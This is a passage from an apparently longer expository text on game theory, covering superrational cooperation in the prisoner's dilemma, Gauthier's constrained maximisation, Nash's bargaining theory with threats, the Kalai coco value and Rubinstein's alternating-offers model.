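The programs in the previous section cooperate because each one checks the other and would defect if the check failed. Philosophers have proposed two ways for rational agents to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma without any such response. According to the copy argument, two people who reason alike will choose alike, so each should cooperate even though neither can see or respond to what the other does. David Gauthier's theory of constrained maximisation holds that a person benefits from being disposed to keep agreements, and that a rational person will therefore keep them even when nobody could punish a breach.

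### Choosing alike

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should both cooperate. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, quote a version of the argument by J. V. Howard, who compares the players to two good students who do the same sum and get the same answer. Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, called players who reason in this way "superrational". The argument has five steps:

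1. The players are in the same situation and choose by reasoning alone.
2. Valid reasoning leads everyone who starts from the same information to the same answer.
3. The players will therefore either both cooperate or both defect.
4. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.
5. Each should therefore cooperate.

Hofstadter imagines two children in different counties who each divide 507 by 13 and get 39, though neither influences the other. When someone objects that the other players have already sealed their choices in envelopes, he similarly replies that if you reach a choice by logic, they have already reached the same one. Randomising doesn't help, because if both players cooperate with probability *p*, each player's expected payoff is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which is highest when *p* is 1.

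In 1983, Hofstadter tried the game on 20 friends. Each sent him a single choice, which he matched against the choices of the other 19, with the standard payoffs in dollars. Everyone would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate, but 14 defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. Some of the six cooperated for reasons other than expecting the others to reason as they did. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to name him as a defector. Evidently, clever people who receive the same letter don't necessarily make the same choice.

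One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, came close to Hofstadter's argument. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that the others were like him, and correctly predicted that six or seven would cooperate. He then worked out that he would earn about three times as much by defecting. He treated his inclinations, but not his final choice, as evidence about the others.

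The economist Ken Binmore objected to relying on similarity. In a 1987 passage quoted by LaVictoire and colleagues, he argues that a rational player must also be able to deal with opponents who reason differently, and to exploit their mistakes. He compares a player who can't to a bridge expert who usually loses but insists he would have won if his opponents had played correctly.

The argument also has a gap between steps 4 and 5. The first three steps are compatible with mutual defection, since valid reasoning might lead everyone to defect. In that case, no rational player could bring about mutual cooperation, however much better it would be. Step 5 requires assuming that an agent should take its own choice as evidence of what the other player will do, and choose accordingly. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is rational.

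### How similar the players must be

Evidential decision theorists hold that an agent should choose the action with the highest expected payoff, given that the agent performs it. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *s*, whichever choice you make. Your expected payoff is 3*s* if you cooperate and *s* + 5(1 − *s*), or 5 − 4*s*, if you defect. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if *s* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

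| Chance that the other player chooses as you do | Expected payoff if you cooperate | Expected payoff if you defect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 71.4% (5/7) | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 |

The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* compares the game to Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he predicted that you would take only that box. A prisoner's dilemma has the same structure if cooperating gives the other player $1,000,000 and defecting gives you $1,000. With those payoffs, an evidential reasoner cooperates if *s* exceeds 50.05 percent.

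You might also be unsure whether the other player resembles you at all. Suppose that with probability *r* the other player is an exact copy, and otherwise is a stranger who cooperates with probability *f* whatever you do. The number *r* then measures the correlation between your choices, since it is how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if you do. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if

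2*r* > (1 − *r*)(1 + *f*).

This condition for an evidential reasoner to cooperate in a single choice also determines whether a gene for cooperation spreads among relatives under assortative matching, so the required *r* again lies between 1/3 and 1/2. If strangers are equally likely to cooperate or defect, the required *r* is 3/7, which corresponds to an *s* of 5/7.

Causal decision theorists reply that only the effects of a choice matter. Let *q* be the probability that the other player cooperates. Your choice can't change *q*, so you expect 3*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + *q*, even against an exact copy. A causal reasoner and its copy therefore get 1 each, while an evidential reasoner and its copy get 3 each. A causal theorist can envy the cooperators and still think they chose badly, because each would have got 5 instead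 of 3 by defecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both positions still have committed supporters.

If the evidential theorists are right, the copy argument refutes the claim that cooperation requires conditional responses. Neither copy observes the other, so neither can withhold anything from a defector. If one malfunctioned at the last moment and defected, it would get 5. An evidential reasoner who considers defecting expects to get only 1, as it would if the other player punished defection, but it expects this because its own defection would be evidence that its copy is defecting too. If the causal theorists are right, rational copies defect, so they are not a counterexample.

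Even on the evidential view, the counterexample is narrow. Two robots that only ever play against robots of the same model can cooperate without checking whether the other player is similar. But an agent that first has to find this out, and would defect if the other player wasn't similar, is still following a conditional policy.

### When players see only how similar they are

Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study agents that have to find out how similar they are. Each player submits a policy for playing a game. The policy receives a single number that indicates, with some random error, how different the two policies are, but it does not see the other player's code. Submitting a different policy changes the number the other policy receives, and so can change what the other policy does. Causal and evidential decision theorists can therefore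 accept the same analysis.

In one example, each player chooses a threshold *θ*, and its policy cooperates if the reported difference is at most *θ*. The reported difference is |*θ*₁ − *θ*₂| + *Z*, where *Z* is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both players choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate.

Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold by a small amount *x*. This also raises the difference reported to both players by *x*, so player 1 now defects with probability 2*x* and player 2 with probability *x*. Oesterheld and colleagues use a milder prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting on a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5. Player 1 gains 2*x* from its own defections and loses 3*x* from player 2's. Its expected payoff falls from 3 to 3 − *x*, so it has no reason to lower its threshold.

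With the standard payoffs, player 1 would instead expect 3 + *x* − 2*x*². It would gain by lowering its threshold slightly, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. The highest threshold that both players can choose in equilibrium is 2/3, at which each cooperates two-thirds of the time. Full cooperation becomes possible again if the measure is made more sensitive by counting the gap between the thresholds twice.

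Threshold policies again rely on conditional defection. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that policies that always cooperate can't form a cooperative equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma with a natural measure of difference, because the other player could defect without consequence. They also prove a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's, with the same minimax punishment, but it uses a suitable measure of difference instead of comparing code.

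More natural measures of similarity support fewer outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues consider symmetric games in which each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, such as the donation game. They show that both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on, provided the measure meets a few conditions. One condition is that no policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does. The payoffs are equal because a player getting less could submit a copy of the other player's policy. This result excludes many of the unequal outcomes that players can sustain when they see each other's full code, though mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

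Oesterheld and colleagues also trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays each player −1 and mutual defection pays −5. Networks that started from random settings and took turns learning to respond to each other generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of about −5.3 over 26 runs. In another 28 runs, each network first practised against copies of itself and against random opponents, and learned to cooperate with similar policies and move towards defection as the difference grew. When these networks then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.8.

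### Constrained maximisation

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) asks, as Hobbes's Foole did, why anyone should keep an agreement if they would gain by breaking it. He distinguishes two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for itself. A constrained maximiser carries out its part of a fair and mutually beneficial agreement, even if it could gain by cheating. Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that the agreement may be hypothetical, and that a constrained maximiser does its part only if it has assurance that the others will do theirs.

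Gauthier argues that the constrained disposition is the more profitable one if people can partly see each other's dispositions. With the standard payoffs, the comparison works as follows. Suppose that players meet at random and a share *f* of them are constrained maximisers. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. With probability *q*, a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for one of its own kind and cooperates with it. The expected payoffs are then:

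- **Constrained maximiser:** *f*(1 + 2*p*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*fp* − (1 − *f*)*q*
- **Straightforward maximiser:** *f*(1 + 4*q*) + (1 − *f*), or 1 + 4*fq*

The constrained maximiser does better if *p*/*q* is greater than 3/2 + 1/(2*f*).

| Share of constrained maximisers | Ratio that *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 1% | 51.5 |

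Constrained maximisers do better when dispositions are fully visible (*p* = 1 and *q* = 0), however few of them there are, and worse when dispositions are invisible (*p* = *q*). *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel, 2020) examines two arguments that Gauthier discusses about fully visible agents, one for each disposition. Straightforward maximisation would be better if other people treated both types alike, but people who can tell the types apart have no reason to do so.

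Gauthier thinks that real people are "translucent", between these extremes. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, for example, constrained maximisation is advantageous only when more than a fifth of the population practises it. Gauthier accepts that a constrained maximiser would do badly in a world of Fooles. Choosing a disposition therefore resembles a stag hunt, because it is worth being a constrained maximiser only if enough others are.

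Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that the argument may apply only to one actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The comparison holds *f* fixed while one person decides, but when everyone is deciding, *f* depends on what they all choose. This is a problem if the argument is meant to show what everyone should choose.

A constrained maximiser also defects on anyone it recognises as a straightforward maximiser, which keeps *q* below *p*. For people who cooperated with everyone, *p* and *q* would both be 1, and straightforward maximisers would always do better than them. Gauthier's theory is therefore consistent with the claim that cooperation requires conditional responses. It counts against the claim that cooperation requires costly punishment, since constrained maximisers do nothing to cheats beyond declining to cooperate with them. They may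 even be milder than necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Peter Danielson's rival strategy, reciprocal cooperation, which exploits unconditional cooperators, as PrudentBot does.

### Appearing to be cooperative

One objection to Gauthier is that an agent only needs to look like a constrained maximiser. If a fraud is so convincing that constrained maximisers cooperate with it as often as they do with each other, its expected payoff is 1 + 4*fp*, which is always higher than a genuine constrained maximiser's.

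Gauthier replies that people are translucent enough to make such fraud unprofitable. Hobbes answered the Foole similarly, saying that a covenant-breaker can stay in a confederacy only through other people's errors. Sugden calls this part of Gauthier's case informal speculation, and notes that it combines a theory of perfectly rational actors with empirical claims about real people. Constrained maximisers have a strong incentive to get better at detecting frauds. With a *p* of 0.8, halving *q* from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the share of constrained maximisers needed from 1/5 to 1/13. But frauds also have an incentive to get better at deceiving. The argument may apply better to firms and countries, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests are more transparent than individuals because they may have to deliberate in public.

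### Acting on the disposition

The other main objection applies even if nobody can fake the disposition. Suppose a constrained maximiser's partner has already cooperated. The constrained maximiser gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, and nothing it does now can change how its partner saw it earlier, so it seems to have no reason to cooperate.

Gauthier answers that it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire, as MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?*. But this can't be true of every disposition. Suppose a millionaire pays you a fortune to take a pill that gives you a strong disposition to throw your phone into the sea the next time you see a ferry. You should probably take the pill, but if you can resist the urge when the ferry arrives, it is hard to see why you should throw the phone. A defender of Gauthier could reply that the millionaire pays you regardless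 of what you do later, whereas your partner cooperates only because it correctly expects you to cooperate. The difference is real, but a causal decision theorist will still say that you should defect once your partner has moved.

If a cooperative disposition is a mechanism that the agent can't override, the agent has made a commitment, and its later cooperation isn't a choice that could be rational or irrational. Danielson approaches the problem as a designer of artificial agents, for whom such a mechanism is enough. If the disposition is instead a new preference for keeping agreements, the payoffs have changed and the agent may no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

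Gauthier instead needs a theory of rational choice under which an agent should do its part in a joint plan even though it would prefer the result of cheating. Sugden relates this to team reasoning, in which people ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the others will do?" He gives the example of two footballers who must each choose left or right without communicating. Their team has a 10 percent chance of scoring if both go left, an 11 percent chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise. Going right is better for each player only if the other does too, so neither can work out which way to go by reasoning individually, but as a team they should obviously both go right. Sugden defends Gauthier's theory on the practical ground that people who follow it do better. But in an essay published in 2013, Gauthier gave up the idea that rational agents cooperate by constraining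 the pursuit of their own utility.

If Gauthier's original theory is correct, a rational agent can keep an agreement without fearing any response to a breach. Two constrained maximisers who recognise each other would cooperate even in the last round of a repeated game, where backward induction leads ordinary players to defect. They would still respond to each other's dispositions, so their cooperation doesn't refute the conditional-response claim. On the standard theory of rational choice, rational players would cooperate in the last round only if they had bound themselves beforehand or had come to value keeping agreements for its own sake.

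The principle that it is rational to act on a profitable disposition would also justify carrying out some threats. An agent might profit from being visibly disposed to burn the barn of anyone who refuses its demands. If someone refused anyway, the principle would make it rational for the agent to burn the barn, even at a loss to itself. A further rule, such as Gauthier's rule against worsening the situation of others, could exclude the threat from the start.

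## How threats shift the terms of a bargain

Even agents who are certain to keep their agreements may threaten each other over the terms. The mathematician John Nash developed the standard theory of how much an agent can gain by making threats, starting with a case in which nobody can make them.

### Bargaining from a fixed disagreement point

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considers two people who could collaborate in several ways, where neither can affect the other's well-being without consent. If talks fail, each therefore gets a payoff the other can't change. He also assumes both are highly rational, know each other's preferences and are equally good at bargaining.

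Nash doesn't model the haggling. He sets out conditions that a reasonable agreement should satisfy and proves that only one agreement satisfies them all:

1. No other available agreement is better for both players.
2. If the players' situations are perfectly symmetrical, they gain equally.
3. If the players would choose some agreement from a large set, they would also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.
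4. The choice doesn't depend on the scale on which one measures either player's utility. Nash treats this as part of what utility means, so he doesn't list it separately.

Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the payoffs at the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the feasible pair of payoffs *u*₁ and *u*₂ that maximises the product of the players' gains,

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂),

among the pairs that leave neither player worse off than at the disagreement point.

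To prove this, Nash rescales the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the point with the highest product is (1, 1). No feasible pair can then sum to more than 2, because some lottery between that pair and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetrical square with (1, 1) in the middle of one edge. If every point in the square were available, the first two conditions would require (1, 1) as the solution. By the third condition, removing the unavailable points doesn't change the solution.

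In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Under the solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. By the utilities Nash assigns to the objects, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60.

Money simplifies the problem, because the players can make the most valuable trade and then divide the gains however they like. If the utilities in Nash's example were dollars, the best trade between Bill and Jack would create gains of $18, and each would end up $9 ahead.

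Economists call this case transferable utility. Suppose that two players can produce a total of *M* by agreeing, and that player 1 receives *x* of it. Their gains are *x* − *d*₁ and *M* − *x* − *d*₂, which always add up to *M* − *d*₁ − *d*₂. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is highest when they are equal, so the players split the surplus over the disagreement point in half:

- **Player 1 gets** (*M* + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.
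- **Player 2 gets** (*M* + *d*₂ − *d*₁)/2.

Apart from *M*, only the difference between the disagreement payoffs matters. Player 1 gains 2 whether its own disagreement payoff rises by 4 or player 2's falls by 4. This gives player 1 a reason to make disagreement worse for player 2, if it can.

### Choosing what happens if talks fail

Negotiators often can. Houba and Bolt, in a survey of bargaining models, count as a threat any action outside the negotiating room that affects the parties' positions inside it, such as a union's strike or a country's trade war. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to such situations. The bargaining now has two stages:

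1. Each player chooses a fallback strategy, which Nash calls a threat, and is bound to carry it out if the players don't reach an agreement. The strategy may involve randomising.
2. The players agree on the 1950 solution relative to the disagreement point that their fallbacks produce.

A player chooses its fallback for its effect on the agreement, not because it expects to use it. With transferable utility, player 1 wants to maximize *d*₁ − *d*₂ and player 2 wants to minimize it. The first stage is therefore a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every finite such game has a value, a number *D* such that player 1 can guarantee a difference of at least *D* and player 2 can keep it to at most *D*. Player 1 gets (*M* + *D*)/2 and player 2 gets (*M* − *D*)/2.

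Suppose *M* is 10 and each player gets 0 if talks fail peacefully. Player 1 can instead commit to harming player 2 by 6, losing 2 itself. Player 2 can commit to harming player 1 by 4, losing 1 itself. If both carry out their threats, player 1 loses 6 in total and player 2 loses 7.

| Fallbacks | Disagreement point | *d*₁ − *d*₂ | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither harms the other | 0, 0 | 0 | 5, 5 |
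| Only player 1 harms | −2, −6 | 4 | 7, 3 |
| Only player 2 harms | −4, −1 | −3 | 3.5, 6.5 |
| Both harm each other | −6, −7 | 1 | 5.5, 4.5 |

Player 1's threat raises its share by 2 whether or not player 2 makes one, and player 2's threat raises its own share by 1.5 in either case. So both threaten, and they agree on 5.5 for player 1 and 4.5 for player 2. Player 2 gets less than it would if neither player threatened, but more than the 3 it would get if only player 1 did.

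In general, if carrying out a threat would reduce the other player's payoff by *h* and the threatener's by *c*, making the threat shifts (*h* − *c*)/2 from the other player to the threatener. A threat therefore benefits the threatener only if carrying it out would hurt the other player more. This means the most harmful threat isn't always the best one. Player 1 would gain only 0.5 by threatening to cause a loss of 20 if it would lose 19 itself, but would gain 1 by threatening to cause a loss of 2 if it would lose nothing.

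The size of the shift also doesn't depend on *M*. If the players had nothing to gain by working together (*M* = 0) and only player 1 could do harm, player 2 would pay player 1 a sum of 2 to be left alone.

### Why the threatener's own loss matters

This rule seems to conflict with Schelling's view that the threatener's own loss is irrelevant once the commitment is firm and known. But in Schelling's example, a man who threatens to shoot himself unless you give him a slice of toast has committed to both a demand and an action, so you can only hand over the toast or let him carry out the threat.

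In Nash's model, the players commit only to what they will do if talks fail. They still have to agree on a division, and each wants to avoid the disagreement point, which is the outcome if they don't agree. The more player 1 would lose at the disagreement point, the more it will concede to reach a deal.

If player 1 could also commit to a final demand, it could do far better. In the example where only player 1 can do harm, it could demand 15 units even though there are only 10 to divide. Player 2 would have to supply the other 5 and would end up with −5, which is still better than the −6 it would get by refusing. Nash rules this out by assuming that the players have equal bargaining skill. His theory therefore measures the advantage a player gets from being able to do harm, separately from any advantage of making the first or firmest demand.

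### Fallbacks that are not threats

Nash uses "threat" for any fallback, even one the player would have chosen anyway. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give an example with two hot-dog vendors, who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

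| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at the airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Vendor 1 at the beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and earn $300 and $100. In Nash's theory, going to the beach is also each vendor's best fallback. If they can sign a contract but can't pay each other, Nash's solution is to toss a coin each day for the beach, which gives them $420 and $140 on average. If they can also pay each other, vendor 1 always takes the beach and vendor 2 the airport, and together they earn $680. The formula gives vendor 1 (680 + 300 − 100)/2 = $440 and vendor 2 the remaining $240. Vendor 2 earns $80 of that at the airport, and vendor 1 pays it the other $160.

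Neither vendor is making a threat under the counterfactual baseline, because each would go to the beach even if doing so influenced nobody. Vendor 2 is pointing out what will happen if the vendors don't make a deal.

In the *M* = 10 example, by contrast, player 1 would never give up 2 to harm player 2 if doing so had no influence on the bargain. Player 1's fallback is a coercive threat, and carrying it out would be costly punishment. The same formula covers both cases, so a bargain can fit Nash's theory without involving extortion.

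### Threats settle the division, not whether there is a deal

The players in Nash's theory reach an efficient agreement whatever fallbacks they choose, so the final payoffs add up to 10 in every row of the table for *M* = 10. When both players threaten, the disagreement payoffs add up to −13, so the players gain 23 by agreeing, compared with 10 if neither threatens. Harsher threats make agreement more important, but they don't increase the total the players divide.

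Two players who can't harm each other agree to take 5 each, and the ability to do harm only changes how much each player gets. This counts against the claim that agents need coercive threats to cooperate.

The result follows partly from the theory's assumptions, though. Nash requires a solution to be efficient, and he assumes that the players know each other's preferences and that someone will enforce the agreement. In his theory, threats therefore can't help with enforcement or cause talks to break down through a misunderstanding.

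For the same reason, nobody ever carries out a threat. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates this with two professional wrestlers. The winner of their match gets $1,000, and the two share a $500 bonus if they choreograph a good show instead of really fighting. If wrestler 1 would win a real fight with probability *p*, the fallback of fighting gives them expected payoffs of 1000*p* and 1000(1 − *p*). Each should get that payoff plus half the bonus, so wrestler 1 should get 1000*p* + 250. If *p* is 0.7, wrestler 1 should get $950 and wrestler 2 should get $550.

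If the wrestlers disagree about who is stronger, Kalai and Kalai suggest that they hold a private practice match, or even arm-wrestle, and give $1,250 to the winner and $250 to the loser. The division still depends on who wins a fight, but the public match can be a good show.

The theory also depends on the threats being binding. If talks failed, player 1 would be better off by 2 leaving player 2 alone than carrying out its threat, so the threat would not be credible without a commitment. Kalai and Kalai quote a 1972 definition by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, under which a bargaining situation has "variable threats" only if each player can choose among several ways to retaliate and can commit itself to the one it chooses. Otherwise the threats are fixed, and the 1950 theory applies. Whether real bargainers can make such commitments, and what they would have to give up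 to do so, is a separate problem.

Some evidence suggests that Nash's solution doesn't depend on his two-stage procedure. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games*, study players who meet repeatedly, can sign contracts, and may be stubborn types who never change their demands. A player in this model can guarantee herself almost exactly her payoff in Nash's theory. She does so by imitating a stubborn type who demands that payoff, accepts nothing less, and keeps taking the action Nash recommends as a threat until the other side concedes. Although the folk theorem allows a huge range of outcomes in repeated games, this model selects nearly a single one. The players carry out their threats while they wait, however, so any delay lowers their payoffs. In a later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*,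 Abreu and Pearce add that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in an infinitely repeated game than in Nash's original one.

### The coco value

Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai found a simpler way to state the same solution. With transferable utility, one can split any two-player game into two parts. If the players' payoffs in some cell of the table are *a* and *b*, then

(*a*, *b*) = ((*a* + *b*)/2, (*a* + *b*)/2) + ((*a* − *b*)/2, (*b* − *a*)/2).

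The first part is a team game, in which both players always receive the same payoff. The second is a zero-sum game, in which each tries to do better than the other. The cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is the best payoff in the team game plus the value of the zero-sum game. For the hot-dog vendors, the team game is worth $340 to each, and the zero-sum game is worth $100 to vendor 1 and −$100 to vendor 2. Vendor 1 therefore gets $440 and vendor 2 gets $240, as before.

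The two formulas agree because the best payoff in the team game is *M*/2 and the value of the zero-sum game is *D*/2. Kalai and Kalai point out that several other solutions game theorists proposed between 1953 and 1978 also give the same result when the players can pay each other. These solutions differ when the players can't.

Kalai and Kalai also give the solution its own axioms. Nash's conditions apply to the second stage of his theory, after the players have chosen their threats, whereas these apply to the game as a whole. For games in which the players have no private information, there are five:

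1. **Efficiency.** The players' values add up to the highest total they can achieve.
2. **Shift invariance.** Adding a constant to a player's payoff in every cell adds the same constant to its value.
3. **Payoff dominance.** A player who gets more than the other in every cell has a value at least as high as the other's.
4. **Redundant strategies.** Adding or removing a strategy that only duplicates a mixture of others changes nothing.
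5. **Monotonicity.** Giving a player an additional strategy never lowers its value.

None of these axioms mentions threats, but together they imply Nash's threat formula. By shift invariance, it is enough to consider a game whose coco value is (0, 0) and show that the axioms allow no other value. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Since the zero-sum part is worth 0, player 1 has a strategy that leaves it at least as well off as player 2, whatever player 2 does.
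2. Give player 2 a new option that pays both players 0. By monotonicity, player 2's value doesn't fall. The highest total is still 0, so player 1's value doesn't rise.
3. Now remove all of player 1's options except the strategy from step 1. By monotonicity and the axiom about redundant strategies, player 1's value doesn't rise here either.
4. In this reduced game, player 1 never gets less than player 2, so by payoff dominance its value is at least as high. The values still add up to 0, so player 1's is at least 0. It must therefore have been at least 0 in the original game.
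5. The same argument works for player 2. Since the two values add up to 0, both are exactly 0.

The coco value takes account of how much carrying out a threat would reduce the threatener's own payoff. Kalai and Kalai compare two games in which player 1 can either give both players 2 or reduce player 2's payoff to 0. In the first game, player 1 still gets 2 if it harms player 2, and the coco value is (3, 1). In the second, harming player 2 would greatly reduce player 1's own payoff, and the coco value is (2, 2).

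Another common solution gives (3, 1) in both games, because it considers separately the least each player can guarantee itself and ignores how much the other player loses by holding it to that minimum. Kalai and Kalai call the harm in the first game a "credible threat" and that in the second a "noncredible" one, but they don't use these words in the sense of subgame perfection. If inflicting the harm would leave player 1 with 1 instead of 2, player 1 would rather not do it, but the coco value would still be (2.5, 1.5).

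*Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) extends the value to any number of players. It considers every way of dividing the players into two opposing camps, and one of its axioms is that all players get the same amount if no group has an effective threat. Kohlberg and Neyman apply the theory to a public official who can grant or refuse building permits. In the simplest case, an official who gains and loses nothing either way can block a project worth $10 million to a developer. Under the two-player formula, the official's power to refuse is worth $5 million. This is a plausible estimate of the bribe, but few people would call it the official's fair share.

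### Rewarding the power to harm

The main complaint about the coco value, raised by Diffractor, is that a rule of this kind gives everyone a reason to invent "increasingly nasty ways to hurt their foes". The purpose would be to get better terms, not to carry out the harm. If you acquire an option that you don't care about and that your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, the formula entitles you to $500 for not using it.

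Diffractor blames the monotonicity axiom, which says that giving a player an additional option never hurts that player. Consider a game of chicken between two drivers. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 2. If both swerve, each gets 1, and if they crash, each gets −10. The coco value is (1, 1). Suppose that driver 1's car never had a steering wheel. Diffractor argues that any sensible opponent would swerve, so driver 1 would get 2. If someone then fitted a steering wheel, driver 2 would demand that driver 1 swerve some of the time, and the additional option would leave driver 1 worse off, contrary to the axiom. The coco value is (1, 1) even without the steering wheel, because driver 2 can still threaten to crash.

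The objection applies to the third step of the proof, in which player 1 has only its threat left. You might concede a lot to someone who could do nothing except harm you, but it doesn't follow that you should concede as much to someone who could choose not to. A commenter replied to Diffractor that agents are free to choose their policies, and that a driver with a steering wheel can choose the policy of going straight if talks fail. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a freely chosen commitment should get the same response as a physical constraint.

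Kalai and Kalai defend monotonicity with a story about two neighbours who share a lawn. Watering it is worth 1 to the neighbour who does the work and 5 to the other. The coco value is (3, 3), so one waters and the other pays her 2. If player 2's sprinkler broke, player 1 would still water the lawn without being paid, since she prefers 1 to 0, and player 2 would get 5. If an arbitrator accepted this as the solution, each neighbour would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. The coco value still gives them 3 each after the sprinkler breaks, because player 1 can threaten to let the lawn die.

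Kalai and Kalai concede that this may be the wrong answer if player 1 owns the lawn and player 2 just enjoys looking at it. It may then seem unfair for player 1 to charge for watering her own grass, and payoffs of 1 and 5 may be more reasonable. The game's payoffs are the same in both stories, so any formula based only on those payoffs must give the same answer for both.

Rewarding players for losing options encourages them to destroy their sprinklers and steering wheels, while rewarding them for gaining options encourages them to acquire weapons. Both can be wasteful. In the *M* = 10 example, suppose that players can do harm only if they buy weapons before they bargain, at a price of 1.5 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Their payoffs after paying for any weapons are as follows.

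| | Player 2 stays unarmed | Player 2 arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stays unarmed** | 5, 5 | 3.5, 5.5 |
| **Player 1 arms** | 5.5, 3 | 4, 3.5 |

Each player does better by arming, whatever the other does, but if both arm, both are worse off than if neither had. They never use the weapons and the final bargain wastes nothing, but they have already spent a quarter of the 10 units on arming. The decision to arm is a prisoner's dilemma, and to avoid it the players would need an agreement they could enforce before they start to bargain.

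## Which bargaining threats are credible and what they cost

Nash's 1953 theory assumes that both players will carry out their threats if talks fail. Most real bargainers can change their minds, so their opponents have to judge which threats they would still want to carry out after talks fail. If both sides bind themselves, their positions may be incompatible.

### Bargaining with nothing but delay

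In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model in which delay is the only pressure either side can apply. Two players divide a pie of size 1. Player 1 proposes a division, and player 2 accepts or refuses. If player 2 refuses, it proposes a division in the next round, and they take turns until someone accepts. As in repeated games, a payoff in the next round is worth only δ times as much as the same payoff now. If they never agree, both get nothing.

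Osborne (2018) shows in the lecture slides *ECO2030* that the result is lopsided when both players know which round is the last. With one round, player 1 demands the whole pie, because player 2 gets nothing by refusing. With two rounds and a discount factor of 0.9, player 2 could refuse and then demand the whole pie, which is worth 0.9 to it now. Player 1 therefore has to offer 0.9 and keeps only 0.1. With three rounds, player 1 keeps 0.91.

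If there is no last round, neither player has this advantage. Let *x* be the share a player gets when it proposes. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer one round later, so refusing is worth δ*x* to it. The proposer offers exactly that much and keeps the rest:

*x* = 1 − δ*x*, so *x* = 1/(1 + δ).

With a δ of 0.9, the proposer gets 1/1.9, or about 0.526, and the responder gets about 0.474. They agree in the first round, so neither has to wait.

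Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, present a shorter proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. For equally patient players, it goes as follows:

1. Let *M* be the largest share and *m* the smallest share that a proposer gets in any subgame perfect equilibrium.
2. A responder can't get more than δ*M* by refusing, so it accepts any offer above that. The proposer can therefore secure almost 1 − δ*M*, which means that *m* ≥ 1 − δ*M*.
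3. A responder can get at least δ*m* by refusing, so the proposer never gets more than 1 − δ*m*. This means that *M* ≤ 1 − δ*m*.
4. Together, these give *M* − *m* ≤ δ(*M* − *m*). Since δ is less than 1, *M* and *m* must be equal.

A more patient player does better. If player 2's discount factor falls to 0.8 while player 1's stays at 0.9, player 1 gets about 0.71 of the pie when it proposes first. If each round of delay instead reduces each player's payoff by a fixed amount, the player who loses less per round gets the whole pie when it proposes first, even if the difference is tiny.

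The result also depends on the smallest unit of money and the number of players. If two players can only divide a dollar into whole cents, and δ is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. The same holds when three players take turns proposing and all have to agree, as long as δ is at least 1/2. If one of the three demands more than its planned share, the group can switch to an equilibrium that gives another player everything, so that player has good reason to refuse the demand.

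### Whether refusing an offer is a threat

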